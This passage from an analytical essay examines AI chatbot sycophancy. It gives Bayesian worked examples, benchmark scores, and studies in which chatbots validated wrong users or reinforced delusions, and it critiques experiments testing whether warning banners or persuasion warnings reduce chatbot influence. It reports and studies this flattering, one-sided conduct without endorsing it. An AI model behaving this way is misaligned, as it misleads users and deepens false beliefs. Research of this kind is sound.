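Suppose that s is really 0.5, but the user thinks it is 0.1. After five agreements she is over 99% sure that she is right, when she should be about 88% sure. She thinks her chance of being wrong is less than 1 in 200, but it is about 1 in 9. She allowed for the bias, but not enough. A warning that the AI "may" agree with users even when they are wrong would not have helped her, because it is true for every row of the table and does not give the value of s.

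The user should not apply such a discount to disagreement. A chatbot never says "you are wrong" when it is agreeing automatically, so a disagreement always reflects its own judgment and divides the odds by 4 at any value of s below 1. When s is 0.5, one disagreement outweighs three agreements. A user who responds to a warning by trusting everything the chatbot says a little less will therefore undervalue its disagreements, which are its most informative replies.

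A user who doesn't know s can protect herself by treating a run of agreements as evidence about the chatbot. If she starts out thinking that every value of s is equally likely, five agreements in a row should raise her confidence to only 75%. Even an endless run should never take it past 80%, because the longer the run lasts, the more likely it is that the agreement is automatic. Few people could do this calculation in their heads, but the rough lesson is that when a chatbot has never disagreed with someone, another agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

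There is also no single correct number to print on a warning. Chandra and colleagues use 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of π for leading models, based on tests published in 2025. Newer measurements vary widely. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) gave 18 models more than 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim. Other AI models then rated how much belief each prompt and each answer expressed. A score of 20 means that, on a log-odds scale, the model's expressed belief moved about a fifth as far as the user's.

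In conversation, leading models in August 2026 scored from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers also tested tasks that took a claim for granted, such as writing a sign or a report, and counted only those where accuracy clearly mattered. On these tasks, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. A user who had correctly learned to trust a model's answers to questions could therefore trust its reports too much.

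These scores cannot be used directly as s in the example because they measure how far a model's answers shift, not how often it agrees automatically. They come from single exchanges in English, and their size depends on which AI models wrote and rated the text, although the ranking of the scored models is fairly stable.

### Where real users differ

The simulated user picks her opinions at random, so she sometimes voices one side and sometimes the other, and can see whether the chatbot follows her. Most people keep defending the same view, so they lack this advantage. Suppose a user only ever voices worry about vaccines, and 70% of the headlines she hears are worrying. She would hear that share if vaccines were dangerous and the chatbot were sycophantic a quarter of the time, or if vaccines were safe and the chatbot were sycophantic half the time. She cannot tell which is true, however long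 she talks.

A user could test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with her by arguing the other side. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) recommends starting several separate conversations as someone who is unsure but leans slightly one way or the other, then checking whether the chatbot's evidence changes to match the leaning. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied already run consistency tests like this.

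Without such a test, people seem to be bad at judging how sycophantic a chatbot is. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a study of 24 novices who worked on problems with chatbots that differed in sycophancy. Most did not notice the difference. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. One participant saw that the less sycophantic chatbot warned of more mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas," but thought this might be because of how they had phrased their prompts.

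The worked example also treats each agreement as a fresh judgment, which is unrealistic within one conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The model used what both sides had already written to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion. It fitted much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user's messages, which supports the idea of a feedback loop but does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions.

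Over time, though, the strongest influence in those logs was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A user should therefore give five agreements in one conversation less weight than five independent ones, and even the 88% in the example would be too high.

Unlike the simulated user, real users can also consult other sources. Under the example's assumptions, one agreement from a friend who is right 80% of the time and never agrees automatically is stronger evidence than three agreements from a chatbot with s at 0.5. A second chatbot may be much less useful because it will probably favor the user's side too, as Conlon and Schwardmann found.

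Ghosh and colleagues built a model in which a chatbot's echoing and the user's susceptibility to flattery multiply each other. Above a certain strength, this feedback traps the user at one extreme of opinion. When the researchers added evidence from the internet, strong, genuine evidence could free the user, but evidence that the chatbot had chosen to match the user's opinion made the trap deeper. The sources a chatbot cites are therefore no substitute for ones the user finds independently. The model assumes that an informed user has almost no susceptibility to flattery, so it doesn't test whether a warning can produce that resistance.

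People can also end the conversation. A naive user in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues cannot reach 99% certainty in fewer than 12 rounds, so someone who asks one question and leaves avoids that particular outcome. The simulation also counts anyone who reaches that level even once in 100 rounds, including users who later change their minds. But real users decide when to stop, and an agreeable conversation gives them a reason to continue.

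The researchers describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is reasonable for the informed user, who makes the best possible use of what the chatbot tells her, but less convincing for the naive user, who believes every headline. A stubborn person who barely reacts to evidence would be harder to inform than the naive user, but also harder to mislead.

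The largest difference between the simulated user and real people may be in what happens after they notice the bias. The simulated user estimates the chatbot's sycophancy and discounts its replies in the same calculation, so she cannot do one without the other. Real people apparently can, since the warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested clearly lowered their ratings of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves. The simulated user loses nothing by discounting the chatbot's agreement, but if Ruth discounts her chatbot's approval, she has to ask herself again whether she owes her brother an apology.

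## Warnings tested on people talking to agreeable chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also display a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. New York's S9051B, a State Senate bill from the 2025–2026 session, proposed to bar AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. California's AI disclosure does not mention agreement or flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a disclosure of this kind alongside two banners that did mention sycophancy.

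### The label experiment

The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analyzed answers from 2,610. To find people with a suitable conflict, they described up to four ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and asked whether the participant had experienced something very similar. Those who said yes then discussed their own conflict with a chatbot for eight turns.

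Everyone talked to the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." The instructions also told it to be polite and empathic, and not to bring up actions such as apologizing unless the user asked about them. Only the banner above the chat differed:

- One group saw no banner.
- The AI disclosure read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
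- The plain warning identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact warning repeated the plain warning and added that such behavior "has been shown to have negative impacts" on people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's objectivity and the quality of its replies. They also rated their moral trust in it (roughly, whether it seemed honest and well-meaning) and their performance trust (roughly, whether it seemed competent and reliable). They then answered six questions about how much it had made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and one about how likely they were to use it again.

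Two further ratings measured the chatbot's influence. Participants judged whether their behavior in the conflict had been right or wrong. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, meaning whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the perception measures, Ibrahim and colleagues show the intervals on a chart but do not give the numbers.

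| | AI disclosure | Plain warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of replies | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of returning | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
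| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. These effects were small. The largest was on moral trust, where the average person who saw the plain warning scored at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no banner.

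With about 650 people in each group, the intervals for the perception measures should extend roughly 0.11 either side of the estimate. The plain warning could therefore have lowered moral trust by anywhere from 0.07 to 0.29, while the falls in perceived objectivity could be as small as zero. The evidence that the warnings lowered moral trust is fairly strong, but the evidence that they lowered perceived objectivity is borderline.

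The impact warning's results look more certain in the paper than they should. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the banner had no effect. In groups of this size, a d of −0.11 should have a p-value of about 0.05, as it does for the plain warning. For the impact warning, Ibrahim and colleagues report the same d with p-values of 0.010 to 0.012. Their methods section refers to "both studies" but describes only one, so these figures may come from a larger set of participants.

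### Did the warnings fail?

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence. They had decided in advance to draw that conclusion only if the intervals excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more, and to claim a benefit only if the intervals excluded zero.

None of the six influence results met the standard for a benefit. Only two clearly met the standard for no meaningful effect, those for the AI disclosure and the impact warning on willingness to repair. The plain warning might have raised that willingness by as much as 0.17. The two sycophancy warnings might have lowered people's feeling of being in the right by as much as 0.19 and 0.20, and the AI disclosure's interval for that feeling ends right at the limit of 0.15. The paper's abstract accurately says that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence,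 but its title overstates the results by saying that labels do not shift that influence.

The two sycophancy warnings share the same sentence about agreement, so averaging their effects is reasonable. The researchers did not plan or report this average, but a rough calculation from their published figures gives a fall of 0.085 in how much people felt they were in the right, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. Willingness to repair rose by an average of 0.025, and the upper end of its interval, about 0.12, is below the limit. The warnings may therefore have made people slightly less sure they were in the right, but they probably did not make them meaningfully more willing to apologize or make amends.

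A study this size could easily miss a small benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.08, a study would need about 2,450 people per group, nearly four times as many as this one had. The researchers could also have gained precision by asking people to rate how right they felt before the conversation as well as after it. If the two ratings correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first would narrow the interval about as much as doubling the sample.

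The evidence for a contrast between perception and influence is also limited. The warnings lowered objectivity ratings by 0.11 and feeling in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are similar in size, but only the drop in objectivity ratings was statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report a test of whether the warnings changed one more than the other. The contrast is clearer for willingness to repair, which the impact warning barely changed even though it lowered moral trust by 0.16.

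### How much influence there was to remove

Everyone in the experiment talked to the agreeable chatbot, so its influence without a warning is unknown. The warnings' effect of 0.08 could be a large or small part of that influence.

The label experiment copied its agreeable chatbot and influence measures from the *Science* experiment in which people discussed their own conflicts, so the *Science* results can be used to estimate roughly how much of the chatbot's influence the warning removed. In the *Science* experiment, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right than those who talked to a critical one (d of about 0.6). The plain warning's estimated effect would be about an eighth of that difference, and the upper end of its interval about a third. But some of the difference arose because the critical chatbot changed people's minds. If that accounted for half, the warning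 would have removed about a quarter of the agreeable chatbot's influence, and possibly as much as two-thirds.

The agreeable chatbot may have had little influence on willingness to repair, which would leave little for a warning to remove. The difference in the *Science* experiment was only about 0.25. If the chatbot caused half of it, a warning that completely cancelled its influence would have an effect of about 0.125. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, so even a perfect warning could have counted as having no meaningful effect.

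A fifth group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to none would have made these guesses unnecessary.

### Whether more skepticism would mean less influence

Ibrahim and colleagues report a similar result from political discussions, where *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic AI caused. Despite the paper's title, a label of this kind is only the warning part of an inoculation, so its failure is little evidence of whether full inoculation would work.

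The banners in the label experiment changed perceptions only slightly, so perception and influence could still be connected. As a hypothetical example, if lowering someone's rating of an AI's objectivity by one standard deviation made the AI 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive to them, that would be a fairly strong connection. The plain warning lowered objectivity ratings by 0.11 standard deviations, so it would then reduce persuasion by only about 0.03.

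The small effects on influence are therefore compatible with a real connection. On the same assumption, a warning would have to lower perceived objectivity by half a standard deviation to reduce persuasion by 0.15, more than four times the fall that either sycophancy warning produced. A much more convincing warning might work if the connection is real, but if there is none, making people more skeptical of the AI would be pointless.

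A warning might be more convincing if it included a video of the same chatbot validating both sides of a conflict. If Ruth and her brother each ask a chatbot about their argument, for example, she hears it take her side but doesn't hear it tell him that he was right too. Seeing both conversations would show her that the chatbot's support is weak evidence of who was at fault.

Such a video would also address people's failure to notice sycophancy. Hedrih quotes a warning by Rathje and his co-authors that people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" could create echo chambers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, by Bo et al. (2025), most of the novices didn't notice the difference between their chatbots. If this blindness is the main reason agreement persuades people, reducing it should reduce persuasion. An experiment could test this by showing the video to half the participants before they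 talk to an agreeable chatbot.

### Telling people only that it is AI

In the label experiment, the banner disclosing that the chatbot was an AI made no difference, probably because participants already knew. They had joined a study in which they talked to a chatbot, and afterwards they answered questions about "the AI chatbot."

The experiment in which Cheng and colleagues attributed the same advice to a person or an AI was a better test, because the two groups actually held different beliefs about its source. The flattering reply still influenced both groups about equally. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone didn't change their influence either.

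An experiment with written political messages had a similar result. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes how more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some labels attributed the message to an AI and others to a human expert. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain the result.

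These results suggest that an AI disclosure is a poor defense against sycophancy. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't tell users that it is biased toward agreeing with them, or what is wrong with its arguments. California's notice could still serve its purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. An eight-turn chat is also too short to show much about reminders during hours of use, and the label experiment was not a study of minors, the group that most concerns legislators.

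### Why the influence might survive a warning

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for their results. One is that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot when they stop to evaluate it, while sycophancy works through feelings, such as feeling understood. Neither sycophancy warning significantly reduced that feeling.

This fits the explanation but isn't strong evidence for it. The questions were about whether the chatbot had made people feel validated, accepted and cared for. Someone who fully believed a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you" could still answer yes, since they would expect to be validated. A better test would be whether the warnings gave more protection to people who felt less understood than to those who felt deeply understood.

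In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validation made conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts made people more extreme, which also suggests that feelings are not the main cause. An agreeable chatbot gives Ruth reasons as well as comfort. It might say that her brother had provoked her before, or that staying could have made the quarrel worse. A warning that the chatbot may validate her gives her no reason to think either point is false, and doesn't tell her what the chatbot left out.

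If one-sided arguments are the problem, a warning should draw attention to missing evidence. Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that chatbots may present information selectively, and it roughly halved how much people's attitudes changed. However, their chatbot was meant to change people's minds rather than agree with them. None of the banners in the label experiment mentioned selective evidence.

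The second explanation is that people did not think the warning applied to them. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the warning to health advice, which people tend to follow only if they feel personally at risk. They also cite the third-person effect, the belief that persuasion affects other people more than oneself. Ruth could agree that chatbots flatter people who are wrong and still feel sure she was right. The words "even when you are wrong" make it easy for her to think the warning is meant for someone else.

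The banners also greatly understated the problem. They said that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong, but did not disclose that it had instructions to take the user's side whatever had happened. Its approval was therefore no evidence of who was at fault, and a perfectly rational user who knew this would have ignored it.

After the study, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had been assigned its stance and that its approval was not a real judgment of their behavior. They do not report asking participants again whether they had been in the right. A second rating would have been an easy way to test whether blunt, specific information can undo an opinion people have already formed.

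The third explanation is that a label makes people wrongly think they understand how the chatbot works, so they rely on its advice more. The experiment offers little support for this. If this were the main effect, people who saw a warning should have felt more in the right than those who did not. The estimates for both warnings are slightly in the opposite direction, though a false sense of understanding could still have reduced any benefit from the warnings.

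A simpler possibility is that many participants hardly looked at the banner. The paper does not report how many people read or could recall it. If only half read it, and the warnings had no effect on the rest, the effects among readers would be twice as large, at about 0.22 for objectivity and 0.16 for feeling in the right under the plain warning. Designers could make such a warning harder to miss, for example by having the chatbot repeat it whenever it judges the user's behavior. But inattention can't explain why people who believed the source labels in the political study were just as persuaded as everyone else.

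### Whether lower trust is a benefit in itself

A warning could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the outcome of a conversation. People trust agreeable chatbots more than they should, and someone who trusts a chatbot less may consult it less often. Ibrahim and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they say that warnings can reduce dependence on sycophantic AI, but they worry that labels could give users and lawmakers a false sense of protection. This hypothesis is plausible, but they do not report measuring whether participants felt protected.

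The benefit would depend on how much less people actually used the chatbot. The plain warning lowered their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, which puts the average person who saw it at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no banner. The researchers asked about this only once, right after a single conversation. Someone who sees the same banner every day for a year may stop noticing it, or may take it more seriously after catching the chatbot in obvious flattery. The experiment was too short to show which is more likely.

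What people do instead also matters. If Ruth talks to a friend who was at the wedding, she may hear her brother's side of the story. If she switches to another chatbot, it will probably take her side too. If she tells nobody, she avoids the flattery but misses any useful advice a chatbot might have given.

Warnings seem less likely to prevent the slight drop in satisfaction with real social interactions found in the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. In the label experiment, people warned that the chatbot might validate them regardless, and even that this could harm their relationships, reported feeling about as understood as people who got no warning.

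Warnings that reduce trust are most useful if they reduce it for the less trustworthy chatbots. In tests by Naveed and Fain, a simulated user repeatedly pressed chatbots to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version trusted it less than people who used the ordinary version trusted theirs. Putting a warning only on the more sycophantic chatbots might help correct this, but putting it on every chatbot could lower trust in all of them and leave the most accurate one at the same disadvantage.

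Selective labels could also affect how companies train their chatbots. Chatbots are sycophantic partly because people rate agreeable answers more highly. The impact warning lowered ratings of an agreeable chatbot's replies by 0.14 standard deviations. If it lowered ratings of candid replies by less, companies that trained on those ratings would have slightly less incentive to make their chatbots agreeable. Nobody has tested this. A test would need some people who are shown a warning to talk to a candid chatbot.

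Such an experiment would also show whether warnings have a downside. Someone who reads a sycophancy warning should trust the chatbot's criticism more than its approval, but might instead trust everything it says less. If a warning had made Ruth ignore a chatbot's suggestion to call her brother, she would have missed good advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbots. They suggest that a chatbot could include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason through a conflict before it offers any validation. For example, asking Ruth what her brother would say about the quarrel would prompt her to supply the missing side herself. No banner in their experiment prompted people to do this.

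## Warnings against chatbots that argue against the user's view

A short warning seems to protect people from a chatbot that tries to change their political views. Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans and found that it cut the shift in people's attitudes by about half. This is the strongest evidence so far that telling people about AI influence can reduce it. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the label experiment, where warnings had no reliable effect on how people judged their own conduct.

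### The two experiments

Participants rated their position on a political question from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and then rated their position again. The chatbot was instructed to push their rating up if they started below 40 and down if they started above 60, so it argued against everyone with a clear opinion. For people who started in between, the direction was random.

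In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which relied on facts with some participants and on emotional appeals with others. The outcome was the average of five answers. Four were ratings, such as support for denser housing in the participant's own neighborhood. The fifth was whether $100 should go to a charity that fights gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use housing. In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The questions came from a long-running election survey and covered subjects such as the minimum wage and the death penalty.

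Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that AI models can sound "confident and persuasive" without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than informing people. It also said that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may slant or select information to favor one side. In the second experiment, a third group read the general warning plus a specific one that named the question and the direction of persuasion, for example "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE."

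The table shows how much less people's attitudes moved in the chatbot's direction if they had read a warning.

| Experiment and warning | Reduction in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 questions, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 questions, specific warning | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The housing result is clear. Of the other two, one falls just short of statistical significance and the other just reaches it. Only about 1% of participants dropped out of the housing experiment, but in the second experiment 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two warned groups. The differences between these groups were not significant, but dropout could still distort the comparison if the people who left were those who disliked being persuaded.

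Adding a sentence on which way the chatbot would argue reduced the shift by a further 0.27 points, which is far from statistically significant. The reported test implies an interval of roughly three points either side of that estimate, so the extra sentence could have doubled the general warning's benefit or removed most of it. There is good reason to expect a small effect, though, because a chatbot that opposes someone reveals its direction in its first reply. An agreeable chatbot's bias is easier to miss, so a sentence disclosing that it has instructions to take the user's side might help more.

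The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. The label experiment appeared to show the reverse, with a fall in trust and no detectable change in influence, but the two teams measured trust in different things. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used, whereas Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. Someone can decide that one chatbot is pushing an agenda without losing trust in generative AI as a whole.

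Stable trust in AI also doesn't show that the warning made people better at judging which chatbots to resist. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned people would have resisted a balanced account too. The results also don't show that resisting was always wise, since an argument against someone's view may be a good one. Orchinik and Rand raise this issue and call for tests on persuasion that benefits people.

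### Half, or a quarter?

The figure of about half comes from pooling both experiments and measuring the reduction as a share of the unwarned group's shift. That reduction was 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. But when Orchinik and Rand pooled the same data in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, which is only 24% of the average unwarned shift of 8.42 points.

The two results can differ this much because the averages weight the groups differently. Suppose a warning reduces people's shift from 4 points to 2 in one study and from 12 to 6 in another. The warning halves the shift in both studies, and the average shift without a warning is 8 points. But if the first study is much more precise, a pooled estimate of the reduction might weight it nine times as heavily as the second. The pooled reduction would then be 2.4 points, which looks like only 30% of 8.

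Something similar probably happened here. The interval for the housing experiment is about a third as wide as those for the second experiment. Weights in this kind of pooling depend on the square of the precision, so the housing result counts about nine times as much as either of the others. That is why the pooled 2.06 is so close to the housing experiment's 1.81. The average shift of 8.42 has a wide interval, from 0.50 to 16.34, which suggests that the unwarned groups moved by very different amounts. When results vary that much, the method weights them more equally, so the second experiment influenced the 8.42 more than it influenced the 2.06.

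The 48% could be too high because of how it was calculated. Dividing by a large shift makes an estimate look more precise, so the questions on which unwarned people moved furthest count most. The second experiment had only about 27 people per group for each question, so an unwarned group could move unusually far by chance. The warning would then look more effective on that question, and the question would also get more weight.

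Another problem works in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbots argued against people's first answers, this drift looks like persuasion. It affects warned and unwarned people alike, so it doesn't bias the difference between them. But the percentage is that difference divided by a shift that includes the drift, so the share of real persuasion that the warning removed may be larger than the percentage. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that only the comparison between warned and unwarned people gives a clean estimate of cause and effect.

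The evidence that the warning helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it halved the chatbot's influence. Participants also gave their second answers within minutes of the conversation, so the evidence covers only that period. Some may have changed their minds without reporting it because a notice had just told them that the AI might manipulate them.

### Why expecting an argument helps

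Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977) that people who expect a message against their view start thinking of counterarguments before it arrives. On this account, a warning helps people resist by prompting them to use arguments they already have.

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), by Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn, pooled the experiments on forewarning. After receiving a persuasive message, people who had been warned about it had changed their minds less than unwarned people. While still waiting for the message, however, warned people sometimes moved toward the position they expected to hear, mainly on subjects they cared little about. One explanation is that moving a little beforehand lets people avoid feeling gullible later.

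Orchinik and Rand cite both works and persuasion knowledge theory as a basis for their warning. They do not report what participants were thinking, so their experiments can't confirm that counterarguing caused the protection. If it did, the protection may not carry over to agreeable chatbots. Suppose a chatbot told Ruth that she owed her brother an apology. If she had been warned, she would look for objections and easily find them. But if the chatbot took her side, looking for objections would mean arguing her brother's case, which she has little practice doing and doesn't want to do.

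### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Before looking for explanations, we can check how much the political experiments and the label experiment disagree by asking whether the label experiment rules out the possibility that a warning halves an agreeable chatbot's influence.

That requires an estimate of the influence. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, the gap between users of the agreeable and critical chatbots works out to a Cohen's d of about 0.63 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. The next table compares half of each gap with the largest benefit that the label experiment's intervals allow.

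| Effect in Cohen's d | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between agreeable and critical chatbots | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Half of that gap | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Largest benefit allowed, plain warning | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Largest benefit allowed, impact warning | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The intervals for feeling in the right clearly exclude a benefit of 0.32, so neither warning closed half of the gap on that measure. For willingness to repair, the impact warning's interval excludes a benefit of 0.13, but the plain warning's does not.

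However, this test is too hard on the warnings. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so it caused some of the gap. If the agreeable chatbot accounts for half of the gap, halving its influence would lower people's feeling of being in the right by only 0.16 and raise their willingness to repair by about 0.06. Both figures fall within the intervals for both warnings.

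The label experiment therefore rules out that the label halved the effect on feeling in the right only if the agreeable chatbot caused more than about three-fifths of the gap. Nobody has measured the agreeable chatbot's share of the gap in personal conflicts, but it was a little over half in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. If the share is the same in personal conflicts, the sycophancy warnings could have reduced the effect by as large a percentage as the political warnings did. The estimated reductions are smaller, but the data don't rule out one that large.

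The political result can also be converted into standard deviations for comparison. The housing experiment's interval implies that people's final attitudes had a standard deviation of about 12 points after adjusting for their initial attitudes. The warning's effect of 1.81 points is about 0.15 of that. Cohen's d in the label experiment uses the full spread of ratings, and the full spread of housing attitudes is wider than 12 points, so the comparable figure for housing must be below 0.15. If initial and final attitudes correlated at 0.8, it would be about 0.09.

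The sycophancy warnings lowered people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, so although they apparently failed, their effects may have been about the same size as that of the warning that worked. The housing experiment could detect its effect because it had about 1,000 people in each group and recorded each person's starting view. The label experiment was smaller and collected only one rating from each person. Much of the apparent conflict could therefore come from how precisely the two teams measured and from the choice between percentages and standard deviations. This does not establish that the sycophancy warnings had an effect.

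### What else could explain the difference

If the difference is real, the most plausible reason is that the political chatbots mostly argued against their users' views. People could resist them and keep the opinion they already had, whereas resisting a chatbot that agrees means giving up a judgment they like. The same warning could even lead people to reject good advice. If they read that AI may try to manipulate them, they might dismiss a chatbot that criticizes them and keep believing one that agrees.

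The wording is another possible explanation. The political warning described how the chatbot selected information to favor one side. The label banners mentioned agreement and validation, which describe the chatbot's manner rather than any fault in its arguments. One-sided facts seem to account for much of an agreeable chatbot's influence on political views, so a warning about how it selects facts might help against agreeable chatbots too.

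The housing experiment offers a weak test of this idea. If the warning worked by making people suspicious of selected facts, it should have protected them better from the chatbot that relied on facts than from the one that relied on emotion. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across their 32 estimates, which include the estimates for these two chatbots. That counts slightly against the idea, but most of the estimates come from groups so small that the test could have missed a sizable difference. The warning also contained several messages, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people responded to the sentence about selection or the one about manipulation.

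Political opinions may be easier to protect than opinions of oneself, because few people's self-esteem depends on being right about an issue like zoning. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju's finding that warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence a sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. If that result holds up, the difference in topic can't be the whole explanation, because warnings also failed on politics when the chatbot agreed with people. The two political results aren't directly comparable, though, because one concerns overconfidence and the other concerns changes of position.

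The warnings also differed in length and presentation. Participants read the 57-word political warning before the conversation began, while the 16-word plain sycophancy warning stayed in a banner above the chat, where people could ignore it. These differences are a possible explanation that doesn't involve agreement or the self, and designers could easily act on it by showing a sycophancy warning on its own page.

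### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The data from the political experiments may already contain a little evidence on whether the warning's effect depends on the chatbot opposing the user. For people who started between 40 and 60, the side the chatbot argued was chosen at random, so it might have pushed someone who started at 56 further in the direction they already leaned. If the warning protected such people as well as it protected those whose chatbot argued the other way, opposition would matter less than it seems. The test would be weak, because these people leaned only slightly, and Orchinik and Rand do not report it.

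A proper test would vary both the warning and the chatbot's stance. Participants would rate their opinion on an issue, and researchers would randomly assign them a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with it. Half of each group would read the same warning on a separate page before the conversation, and everyone would rate their opinion again afterwards. The warning would have to fit both chatbots, for instance by saying that the AI has instructions to argue for one side and may leave out facts that favor the other.

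Running the experiment on both policy questions and personal conflicts would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of agreement. Some participants could read a warning that the AI may agree with or contradict them whatever the facts, with no mention of selected evidence, to test the wording. The explanations predict different results:

| If the difference comes from... | The experiment should find that... |
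|---|---|
| Opposition | The warning works against the disagreeing chatbot only, on both subjects |
| Wording | The warning about selected evidence works against both chatbots, and the other warning works less well |
| Subject | The warning works against both chatbots on policy, and against neither on personal conflicts |
| How much influence there is to remove | The warning removes a similar share of each chatbot's influence |
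| Whether people read the warning | The warning works against both chatbots on both subjects |

To test for a similar share, the researchers would need to know how much influence each chatbot has without a warning. This would require a group that talked about something unrelated, as in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The researchers could also add the warning to a neutral, balanced chatbot to see whether the warning makes people ignore information they should use.

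Ceiling effects could hide a warning's benefit. A person who starts at 95 out of 100 can hardly become more extreme, so an agreeable chatbot would appear to have no influence on them, and the warning would have no influence to remove. Recruiting people with moderate opinions would avoid this and make the two chatbots more comparable, since each would have room to shift people's opinions.

The experiment would have to be large because it compares two small effects. If the warning's effect differed between the two chatbots by a Cohen's d of 0.1, researchers who measured opinions only at the end would need a total of about 12,500 people in the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they also measured opinions at the start, and the two ratings correlated at 0.8, they would need about 4,500.

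## AI literacy lessons and changed ways of asking

A lesson about chatbots can teach users to give sycophantic answers less weight, or to ask questions in ways that get better answers. If Ruth knows that chatbots side with their users, she can discount her chatbot's approval of her leaving her brother's wedding. She may get less approval to begin with if she is in the habit of asking questions without first saying what she thinks.

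A habit of asking questions differently has an advantage over knowing that AI flatters, because it doesn't require people to reject answers they like. But it only works if the wording changes the AI's answers and people keep up the habit.

### Knowing that chatbots make mistakes

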